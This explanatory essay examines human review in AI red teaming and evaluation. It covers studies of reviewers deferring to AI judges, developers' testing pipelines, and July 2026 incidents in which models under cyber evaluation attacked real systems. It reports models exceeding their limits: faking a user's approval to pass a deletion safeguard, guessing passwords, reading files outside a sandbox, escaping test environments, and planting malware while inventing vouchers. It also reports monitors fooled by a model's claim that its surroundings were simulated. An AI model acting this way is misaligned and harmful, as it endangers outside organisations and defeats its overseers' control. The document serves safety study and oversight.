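Students who copied the Detector's verdict every time would have had a success rate of about 89%, so they clearly did not always defer to it. But a small amount of deference could explain the whole improvement. At the unassisted rate of 4.4%, the 310 assisted attempts would have produced about 14 successes, and students recorded 37 more than that. If the Detector's verdicts led them to record an extra success on about one flag in seven, the rate would have risen just as much with no improvement in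 their attacks.

Some of that persuasion would have helped, since a beginner can overlook a real failure. The Detector also commented on the students' own attacks in the assisted session, so the same doubt applies to their higher success rate there, which may not be evidence of learning.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks and different judgements could both have raised the success rate. They suggest that experts judge the conversations again without knowing which ones involved the agents. One expert could judge all 558 attempts in only about 28 hours if each took three minutes.

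Even then, the experiment couldn't show which agent made the difference, because students had either all three or none. It also couldn't separate the effect of the human-in-the-middle choice of attacks from that of the human-in-the-loop check on verdicts. Giving some students only the Scenario Generator and others only the Detector would begin to do that.

The students' attacks also consisted mostly of single messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks that develop over a long conversation. Professional red teamers with a week to work might ignore the suggestions or use them better, and they would have more time to read a flag before accepting it. The Detector and the target also came from the same family of models, so the Detector may have shared some of the target's blind spots. The experiment is decent evidence that agents help beginners try more things quickly,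 but weaker evidence that they help beginners find more real failures.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A person and a machine can agree because both are right, because both made the same mistake, or because the person copied the machine. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. In the pharmacy's test, a pharmacist who checked every flag correctly would agree with the judge only 60% of the time, while one who approved every flag without reading it would agree 100% of the time.

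Using such labels to grade the model makes the problem worse. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority view was treated as the correct answer. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels first, while others worked without them.

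The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the official answers using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against answers from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against answers from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

Adding reviewers does not protect against the influence of a suggestion they all see. The five people unanimously endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without help, but 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. A testing team could easily mistake such an increase for evidence that the labels are reliable.

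The themes were open to interpretation, so the people who worked alone weren't necessarily right, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. Judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful involves similar interpretation, so the result is fairly relevant to red teaming, but less so to tests with a clear outcome, such as whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address.

For the shopping chatbot, researchers could easily estimate how much the Detector swayed the students. They could run it on the 248 unassisted attempts and count how often students who never saw its answers had chosen the same category. If the rate were also about 96%, the Detector probably had little influence on the assisted students' choice of category, whereas a rate of 50% would mean it probably had a lot.

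### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One possible remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict first, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommended. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this order with trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI advice they received was right for six scenarios and misleading for the other six. One group answered before seeing the advice and could then change its answer, while another saw the advice from the start.

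When the advice was misleading, the group that answered first was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the other group. It copied the misleading answer in full 25.8% of the time, while the other group did so 46.8% of the time. When the advice was right, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 65.2% and 66.2%. The study was too small to rule out that answering first moderately reduces accuracy in those cases, since people who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a better one.

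The order matters most when the machine is often wrong. If the 16-point benefit and the one-point loss are accurate, answering first helps overall when the advice is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Many automated judges have higher error rates than that on difficult replies. But a panel of experts had agreed on the answers to Yan's scenarios, and half the advice was deliberately misleading, so the exact figures won't apply to a red team.

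A second experiment, reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), compared two ways of showing people an AI's answer. In it, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition they saw the AI's answer immediately. In another they decided first, and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Both methods were better than working without AI, but the second was not significantly more accurate overall than the first.

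When the AI was wrong and people saw that it disagreed with them, they usually kept their own correct answer. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement and nobody looked again. Rechecking disagreements, as FAR.AI did, has the same weakness. A team can reduce it by also rechecking a random sample of the replies on which its reviewers and its judge agree.

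Teams can also change what the AI shows people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check sentences written by Gemini for factual errors, a task closer to a red teamer's job than matching faces. They focused on the 280 sentences their AI checker was least sure about. People working alone judged 69.3% of these correctly, compared with 73.3% for people who saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence but not its verdict.

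Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed this benefit. People did much better when the verdict was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. For the shopping chatbot, a similar Detector would highlight the sentence about supplements and the store's rule on medical claims, and leave the student to decide whether the sentence broke the rule.

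Showing people only the evidence may not keep helping, however. In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone. A red team that tests its review screen on new recruits should therefore test it again a few months later. Evidence may also help less with borderline harmful replies, because a web search settles questions of fact more easily than questions of harm.

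None of these three experiments used professional reviewers, but other studies suggest that expertise only partly protects people from an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found moderate anchoring among pathology experts, whether the AI's estimate would have improved their answer or made it worse.

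Red teamers might do better than radiologists, because their job is to distrust an AI system. But that system is the target, and they may be less suspicious of a judge that their own team set up. None of these experiments tested that.

### What practitioners wanted from the results

In a second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four people who work on AI evaluation and risk. Each spent about an hour attacking the chatbot, reading some of the students' records and exploring a dashboard that grouped the results. All four worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, so their requests are better treated as ideas than as evidence of what the profession wants.

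The practitioners wanted to see what the tests had covered as well as what had gone wrong. The dashboard included unsuccessful attacks, so they could tell whether a category with no failures had been attacked fifty times or not at all. One practitioner wanted success rates for each category on the first screen. Another asked who had done the testing and what the "safety" label included.

They disagreed about which failures to deal with first. One started with the most common type and asked whether the model was at fault or a filter was missing. Another put severity before frequency. A third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were.

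The practitioners also wanted to retry successful attacks after a repair to see whether they still worked. This requires the full conversation and its settings, which a short report doesn't contain. It also takes several retries, because a chatbot's replies vary. Even without a repair, an attack that works one time in five will fail a single retry 80% of the time, but it will fail ten retries in a row only about 11% of the time.

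The participants also wanted to test the auditing agents. They asked when the Scenario Generator's strategies had last been updated, whether those included current attacks and why it had proposed a particular message. One worried that its suggestions would "converge upon averages" and wanted a way to make them more varied. Another said of the change in the profession, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Some also feared that companies would use such agents as a first step towards replacing human testers.

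Park and colleagues recommend recording each agent's version, which parts of a report it wrote, and what the person changed. Without a record of the version, a company that replaces its Detector between two tests can't tell whether fewer failures are due to a safer chatbot or a less sensitive Detector.

The dashboard already shows the student's and the Detector's verdicts side by side when they differ. But they differed on the type of failure in only 11 of the 275 flagged cases, and practitioners can't see in how many of the other 264 the student would have chosen the same category on their own. Practitioners could see this if the system saved each student's verdict before revealing the Detector's.

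## Where developers and red teamers put human review

The students in that experiment could read every conversation because each had only a few. A large developer can produce tens of thousands of test transcripts for one model and has to choose which ones a person will read. Developers report that people now work mostly before and after a test run. They write the scenarios and rules beforehand, then read a sample of the results and decide whether to release the model. Models do much of the attacking and judging in between.

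### OpenAI's route from findings to tests, up to 2024

In November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described how OpenAI turned human discoveries into tests that software could repeat. Outside experts explored a new model, often with open-ended instructions. They recorded each finding as a prompt and a response, usually with a category, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. Staff compared the findings with company policy. A model could then use the experts' prompts as starting points to write many more, and a classifier graded the results.

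OpenAI took this approach with DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. Red teamers found that it could produce misleading images and self-harm imagery, and that some tricks still made it produce sexually explicit images. OpenAI picked some of these areas for automated testing and had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the red teamers' own.

In DALL-E 3, a language model reads the user's prompt and writes the request that the image generator receives. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model had refused a forbidden prompt or rewritten it enough. The test graded text before any picture existed, which is quick and cheap but can miss a harmless-sounding request that produces a forbidden picture. Red teamers had found a similar weakness in DALL-E 2, where "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like banned ones, got past the defences against sexual images. Ahmad and colleagues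 don't report how often the GPT-4 classifier agreed with people.

Human red teamers testing GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. No test for this existed yet, and staff had to decide what the model should do instead. They decided that it should keep to its preset voices, and OpenAI then built safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the model departs from those voices. An automated attacker working from a list of known harms would not have been rewarded for finding this behavior.

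OpenAI's staff were in the loop when they ruled on a finding and in the middle when they wrote a new rule for the next round. Ahmad and colleagues sensibly suggest using people where no trusted test exists yet and automating as the tests mature. But the voice imitation case is a success that OpenAI chose to publish. The paper doesn't count the failures that red teamers missed and users found later, so it can't show how well the approach works overall.

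### Hundreds of transcripts out of tens of thousands

By 2026, models had taken over much more of the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied a new model on September 1, gives an unusually detailed picture. Anthropic offers the model as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1. The company's broadest test of its behaviour, an automated audit, divided the work as follows:

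| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing about 2,100 scenario descriptions | Mostly people |
| Probing the target in about 4,100 sessions | Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it with safeguards removed |
| Scoring the target on several dozen kinds of behaviour | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Reading transcripts, across the whole alignment assessment | Experts, with extensive help from models |

The alignment assessment looks for behaviour such as lying, cheating on tasks and escaping restrictions. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for it, and experts read hundreds, probably about one in a hundred. The company's summary describes the selection only as "sampled by a variety of means". The selection method matters more than the number read, because experts who mostly read what the judge had flagged would learn little about what it had missed.

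Reading completions at random is impractical for finding very rare behaviour. Anthropic also monitors Fable 5.1's behaviour in internal use, and its software found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. If something happens once in 10,000 completions, a person who reads 500 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing it and would have to read about 6,900 for an even chance. Some automated selection is therefore necessary, and the people who read the selected cases depend on the software's recall.

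In one of those rare cases, a safeguard blocked deletions unless the user had explicitly approved them, and Fable 5.1 got past it by quoting an approval the user had never written. A testing pipeline run by AI agents could fail the same way if an agent relays the reviewer's verdict. Taking the verdict directly from the reviewer's own account would be safer.

People also read transcripts to explain the scores. For tests of long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify a fictional user's character, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays the user. A new test on political influence campaigns has 16 such scenarios with ten conversations each. The experts then read transcripts from each subject area. They noticed that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, findings that a developer can act on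 more easily than a percentage.

Reading the responses can also show that a worse score is less alarming than it looks. The share of harmless responses to single harmful requests was almost two percentage points lower than for Claude Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. They counted as failures because Anthropic had deliberately set a strict grading rule.

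This reading cannot make up for scenarios that nobody wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the audit's investigations are in English and that the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of models working together.

Anthropic has given a model part of the final review. Mythos 5 compared a near-final draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions and found it accurate, but objected to some omissions. Two of these were observations by outside partners, and Anthropic replied that it couldn't describe them without a third party's permission. The model could comment but not block publication. It also came from the same family as the model under test, so it is better treated as an additional reader than as an independent reviewer.

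### A person between the runs

Anthropic's clearest human-in-the-middle work took place during training. Relatively early in the run, staff reading transcripts noticed that some practice tasks rewarded the model for destructive actions. In a small share of these tasks, the model faced a login screen but had no password, so it learned to guess common ones. In more extreme cases, it created new access keys to get in.

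The staff built a separate test for this behaviour, and every current Claude model they tried guessed passwords in 100% of attempts. They then audited all the tasks in which the model operates a computer. About half encouraged cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic kept those out of future training runs until it could improve them.

Anthropic had already checked these tasks for loopholes, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find them all. It also hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its methods. An approval can therefore go out of date even if the task doesn't change. The same could happen to a safety test that reviewers approved a year ago, if the new target can exploit a weakness the old one couldn't.

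### What outside testers add

Outsiders caught problems that Anthropic's own tests had missed. One partner put Fable 5.1 in a closed test environment, or sandbox, and let it send code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation, but nobody had known to look for it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the evaluation.

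Gray Swan found that it had labelled some of its attack tests on Claude 5 models as runs without extended reasoning, when a default setting had switched reasoning on. The mislabelled results had appeared in earlier system cards. Checking every verdict in those runs wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since each verdict could be correct even if the run was mislabelled.

Choices made before a run can also change which model looks safer. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tries prompt injections on coding agents. Anthropic says it combines search, reinforcement learning and "human-in-the-loop insights", although under the narrower definition, people who improve an attacker between rounds are human-in-the-middle. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5 with reasoning on, so Opus 5 looked safer. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and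 on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, without an extra safeguard that inspects incoming material, the new version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

Even these figures need a person to interpret them. A cybersecurity filter diverted most of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered. The percentages describe the product fairly, but they provide little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

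Human review can also reclassify an apparent failure as acceptable. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working cyberattacks, and reported 11 possible breaks. According to Anthropic, none was a working attack by Fable 5.1 alone. In one, the model had found and repaired a weakness, which is allowed. In the other ten, the testers had split the attack into requests that were each allowed. Six produced no working attack, and the other four needed help from a weaker model.

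This is a reasonable reading of Anthropic's policy, but a real attacker wouldn't care which model combined the pieces. How much the four cases matter depends on whether Fable 5.1's help made a difference. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce similar results without that help. Trajectory Labs could test this by giving the weaker model the same tasks and number of hours without Fable 5.1.

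Outside groups also tested the next model before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluator METR and Frontier Design among them. The 5.2 models voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested, so transcripts of real use become more valuable.

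### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI still uses human attacks in later tests. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, its main new model of September 2026, responded more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red teaming. According to the system card, OpenAI also ran internal and external jailbreak tests, checked that old jailbreaks no longer worked, and attacked the model with its latest automated red teamers, the kind of work for which it built GPT-Red. The cybersecurity tests included standard benchmarks and some tests led by experts, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

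Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, far more than people could read closely. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Without human labels for a sample of each model's tasks, we can't rule out that part of the drop comes from the automated judge missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

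Google's *RESPONSIBILITY & SAFETY* gives a more general description of an internal team that constantly attacks Gemini models with automated methods, alongside the work of the company's safety experts. According to the 2025 AI Agent Index, Google's trust and safety teams and outside raters red-team the Gemini app, but Google doesn't name the raters. After launch, Google combines automated monitoring with human review.

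In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) draw eight lessons from the company's tests of more than 100 products. They recommend automation to cover more ground but conclude that people remain crucial, especially for assessing subjects that require expertise, accounting for cultural differences and judging how a chatbot treats someone in distress. The sample is large but comes entirely from one company's own operations. The team didn't test the same products with and without human reviewers, so the lessons are informed advice and don't measure how much they add.

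### Who can hold back a release

Release decisions are the clearest example of a human-in-the-loop role. Google says that its Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety and security committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Anthropic says that input from outside evaluators contributes to its launch decisions, which gives the evaluators influence but not a veto.

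The power to refuse matters less if nobody knows what result would lead to a refusal. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi makes this objection to Anthropic's decisions on dangerous capabilities. Biology scores rise with each model, and the company judges that they aren't yet too high, but it hasn't made clear what score would be.

Anthropic's decision was disputed even where it had a number to use. One of its thresholds depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of its own AI progress. For the 5.2 models, the estimate was 1.88 times, with a plausible range from 1.62 to 2.28, and Anthropic decided the models hadn't reached the threshold. thezvi argues that a range that includes 2 can't justify confidence in that decision. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

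Some judgement is hard to avoid here because no single test shows whether a model is too dangerous to release, and thezvi thinks most of these decisions turn out well. But a developer could write down in advance which results would delay a launch. Approvers could still depart from that rule but would have to explain why.

### The auditors due by December 31

Six companies have promised to add another layer of human review. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

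After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The list from that meeting has SpaceX in place of xAI. Minimum standards for the internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work before those standards are agreed.

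It is unclear whether the auditors will examine testing pipelines. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the relevant passage, which tasks the auditor with assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". None of the four layers mentions red teaming or automated judges. But the controls include monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and developers do much of that through evaluations, so a broad reading of the auditor's task would include those evaluations.

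A weak audit could still find that a control works "as intended." At the pharmacy, an auditor could confirm that pharmacists had reviewed every flag and conclude that the control was working. A more useful audit would also sample the replies that the judge had passed and check the threat model for gaps.

The accord makes the board committee, not the auditor, responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems. It is also voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing. A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, so it matters a lot whether auditors publish what they checked.

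### Finding people who can judge the results

All of these arrangements need reviewers who understand what they are reading, and understanding it is getting harder. Ahmad and colleagues expected in 2024 that people would need more and more knowledge to judge the risk of a model's output. Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that even specialists may disagree. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model would help with a dangerous project, two experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, which brought the average to 2.

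The experts were rating scenarios they had developed with the model, so part of the gap may come from how each of them used it. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Its science fellows needed their expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. Less expert testers might therefore underestimate how much the model could help a specialist and also accept a plan that wouldn't work.

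People can have relevant expertise without a degree. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, calls for involving the public in evaluating harms beyond just testing finished systems. The study draws on interviews and on observation of public red-teaming events. Such research is good evidence of what red teamers value and what gets in their way, but much weaker evidence of what their methods miss, because interviewees can't describe failures they never noticed.

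### Whether automation wears away the skill

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, an essay by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, warns that automation can weaken the people it is meant to help. It draws on the history of content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from online platforms. Moderators developed specialised knowledge through practice, such as how to recognise terrorist material. Platforms then automated much of the work to save money and go faster. The remaining moderators had to keep up without more support, and many left.

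Automation also gave moderators new, less useful work. Filters could wrongly flag acceptable posts, such as those on LGBTQ+ topics, and moderators had to clear them. In red teaming, a judge with low precision would have the same effect. Reviewers would spend their time dismissing false alarms and get little practice at inventing attacks or noticing that a whole category is missing, which are the skills human-in-the-middle work depends on.

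The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy, and the essay has no measurements of red teamers' skill before and after automation. Moderators also have to deal with whatever users post, while a red team can choose how many tests to run. The students who audited the shopping chatbot may even have shown the opposite effect. Their own attacks had a higher recorded success rate in the session with AI suggestions, although the Detector may have inflated that rate. A company could measure the effect by having its testers attack a model without help every few months and tracking how many confirmed failures they find.

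There is also a strong case for handing over some of the work. Red teamers have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, which Ahmad and colleagues warn can cause psychological harm. Writing hundreds of similar attacks is also tiring. The burden can be heaviest for people from marginalised groups, whom companies often ask to test for abuse aimed at people like them. Sparing them this work has a drawback, since Google DeepMind's STAR project found that members of a targeted group recognise hate speech that outsiders miss.

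But automation doesn't reduce every kind of exposure. If pharmacists read all ten thousand of the chatbot's replies, they would see 200 dangerous ones, or one in 50. If they read only the 250 replies the judge flagged, they would see 150 dangerous ones, or three in every five. If the replies contained hate speech or images of violence instead of wrong doses, reading only the flagged ones would take much less time but could be worse hour for hour, because there would be so few ordinary replies in between.

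The essay suggests using automation to make the material easier to handle while leaving the judgement to people. Software could deal with the obvious violations, turn realistic images into drawings, and introduce new staff to disturbing content gradually. Microsoft's red team recommends letting testers step away when they need to and giving them mental health support. Anthropic, which still uses crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, writes wellness standards into its contracts with the platforms that supply the workers. In its short account of these workers, Anthropic doesn't say how many there are or how much harmful material they read.

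## Evaluations that reached outside systems in July 2026

Reading transcripts after a run is enough oversight only if the run harms nobody. In July 2026, two AI testing organisations discovered that models they were evaluating had attacked real systems outside the test. OpenAI (2026) described both cases on August 4, and each organisation has published its own account.

Both tests measured how well models can carry out cyberattacks, which helps developers decide what safeguards a model needs. They used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. To measure their full ability, the testers ran the models without some of the filters that normally block such work. The testers had told the models to attack, but the models attacked the wrong targets.

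### An open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

On July 25, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began testing seven models in 122 runs to compare a new simulated network with an older one. The instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI also gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but it didn't tell them what they could and couldn't do online.

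According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 actions outside the exercise across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, invented people to vouch for the code and sent messages to real people. A human maintainer rejected the code. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), suggests that the model had mistaken the project for part of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. It used credentials that another lab's model had left in public, opened accounts with outside services and made part of its test machine reachable from the internet.

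Models went outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do so again, because the runs influenced one another. One model left public messages offering to collaborate, and models in later runs found and used its accounts.

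On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on July 25 and gone unnoticed for more than two days. The investigation has found no real-world harm.

### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, had built an exercise about a malicious employee who steals data from a medium-sized company. The name it invented for the fictional company happened to match a real website's domain. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In a test of OpenAI's models, one exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used login details for it.

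The same thing had happened to other customers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public code library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In a third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The news site Semafor reports that Meta's models also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

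Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* maintains that all these disclosures stem from one evaluation scenario and are not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each incident involved a different fictional scenario. A critic quoted by The Record objected that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents one. The disagreement matters in practice because a better name for the fictional company might have prevented the Opus 4.7 attacks but not the malicious software, whereas closing the connection would have prevented both.

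### Which checks existed

The table shows what the organisations reported about their checks. The column for Irregular also draws on Anthropic's account of its own runs there.

| Check | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | None, on purpose | Intended, but the connection was open and nobody had verified it |
| Rules for the model | Networks to attack and some systems to avoid, but no rules for the internet | A false statement that there was no internet, and no limits on where to search |
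| Check of the exercise itself | Missed faulty instructions in some runs | Staff checked the company name but missed the real domain |
| Live monitor that could stop a run | None | None that stopped these runs |
| Review afterwards | All 122 runs, after the security alert | Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs, after an unrelated incident at OpenAI |

Irregular's open connection was probably the easiest fault to catch before launch. Someone could have tested for it in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside address from a test machine. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, and admits that neither company knew about the fault. The name was harder to get right because the real domain wasn't widely known. A check can also go out of date when someone registers a new domain, so Irregular now wants to repeat it before each run.

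AISI deliberately allowed the open connection. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic's checks on its training tasks had gone out of date in the same way.

A person at AISI could also have caught the faulty instructions, which in some runs led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Working through the exercise with the same instructions would probably have exposed the problem. Fixing them wouldn't have been enough, because in some runs models went outside the exercise even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

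The evidence on whether a clear rule would have been enough is mixed. When Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7's runs partway through and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real didn't change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". This is sensible because the instruction still applies if a configuration fails. The description would then be false, which may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

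### Watching a run and stopping it

AISI's security team was on the loop for the institute's network, but nobody had that role for the evaluation. The team's alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system built to follow the test. The maintainer who refused the malicious code was in the loop for the software project and had no connection to AISI. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

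Having a person watch every run would take a lot of staff time. The Anthropic runs that went wrong at Irregular each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If AISI's 122 runs had averaged 20 hours, watching them one at a time would have taken 2,440 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. Reading a small random sample of runs would probably have missed its incidents, which occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

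Even a person who opened the right run might not have recognised the problem, because the record of a simulated cyberattack is full of suspicious activity. According to Irregular, existing monitoring software has the same difficulty and flags most of the attacks the exercise is meant to produce.

An automatic stop condition can avoid much of this difficulty by checking where a model is acting rather than how suspicious its actions look. If a test is meant to be sealed off, any contact with an outside address means something has gone wrong, and software can end the run at once. Such a rule would probably have stopped the Irregular runs early, if it didn't depend on the same faulty configuration. AISI would have needed a more complicated rule because it wanted the models to download tools. It could have allowed only listed websites, or ended any run in which a model opened an account or wrote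 to someone.

Stop conditions can also be useful despite many false alarms. Suppose that a monitor wrongly stops 1% of runs and that one run in 10,000 goes wrong. It will make about 100 false stops for every correct one. Few people would keep investigating that many false alerts carefully while the runs continued. But a false stop in a simulation requires little more than a rerun, whereas a missed incident can cause an outside company to lose its data. With automatic stops, a person decides whether a run may resume instead of whether to stop it.

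A separate incident at OpenAI shows the risk of leaving the decision to stop an evaluation to whoever is on call. Between July 11 and July 13, models in one of its internal cyber evaluations broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models had escaped a closed test environment through previously unknown flaws in a software service it relied on. OpenAI reports in its technical account that a security tool had raised an alert about the same evaluation on June 27, two weeks earlier. Responders traced the activity to the models, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

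On July 5, after the service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Models reached the internet again on July 8. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the break-in, since the models later used a different flaw, but it would have given staff a reason to investigate the models' activity before starting more runs. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

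OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity by default when the monitor raises a severe alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

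A monitor can still be fooled, especially if it relies on a model's own explanation. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its incidents, its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after a run missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and they accepted this.

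People can also override a monitor that is right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use for longer. A team that lets people restart a stopped run should therefore require a stated reason for each restart and check a sample of those decisions.

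### Searching the records afterwards

UK AISI could review all 122 runs within days, using automated scans and expert reading. It had some practice, having earlier analysed 6,390 test transcripts for quality problems such as refusals and faulty tools. A routine review of that kind would probably also have found the outside activity, but only after it had happened.

The Irregular incidents went undetected for much longer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21. Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29. The dates suggest that OpenAI learned of its problem at Irregular because Anthropic had reacted to the Hugging Face incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed anything.

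Anthropic's first search also missed an incident because it left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. The search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had attacked real systems. The missed incident, the fourth, happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

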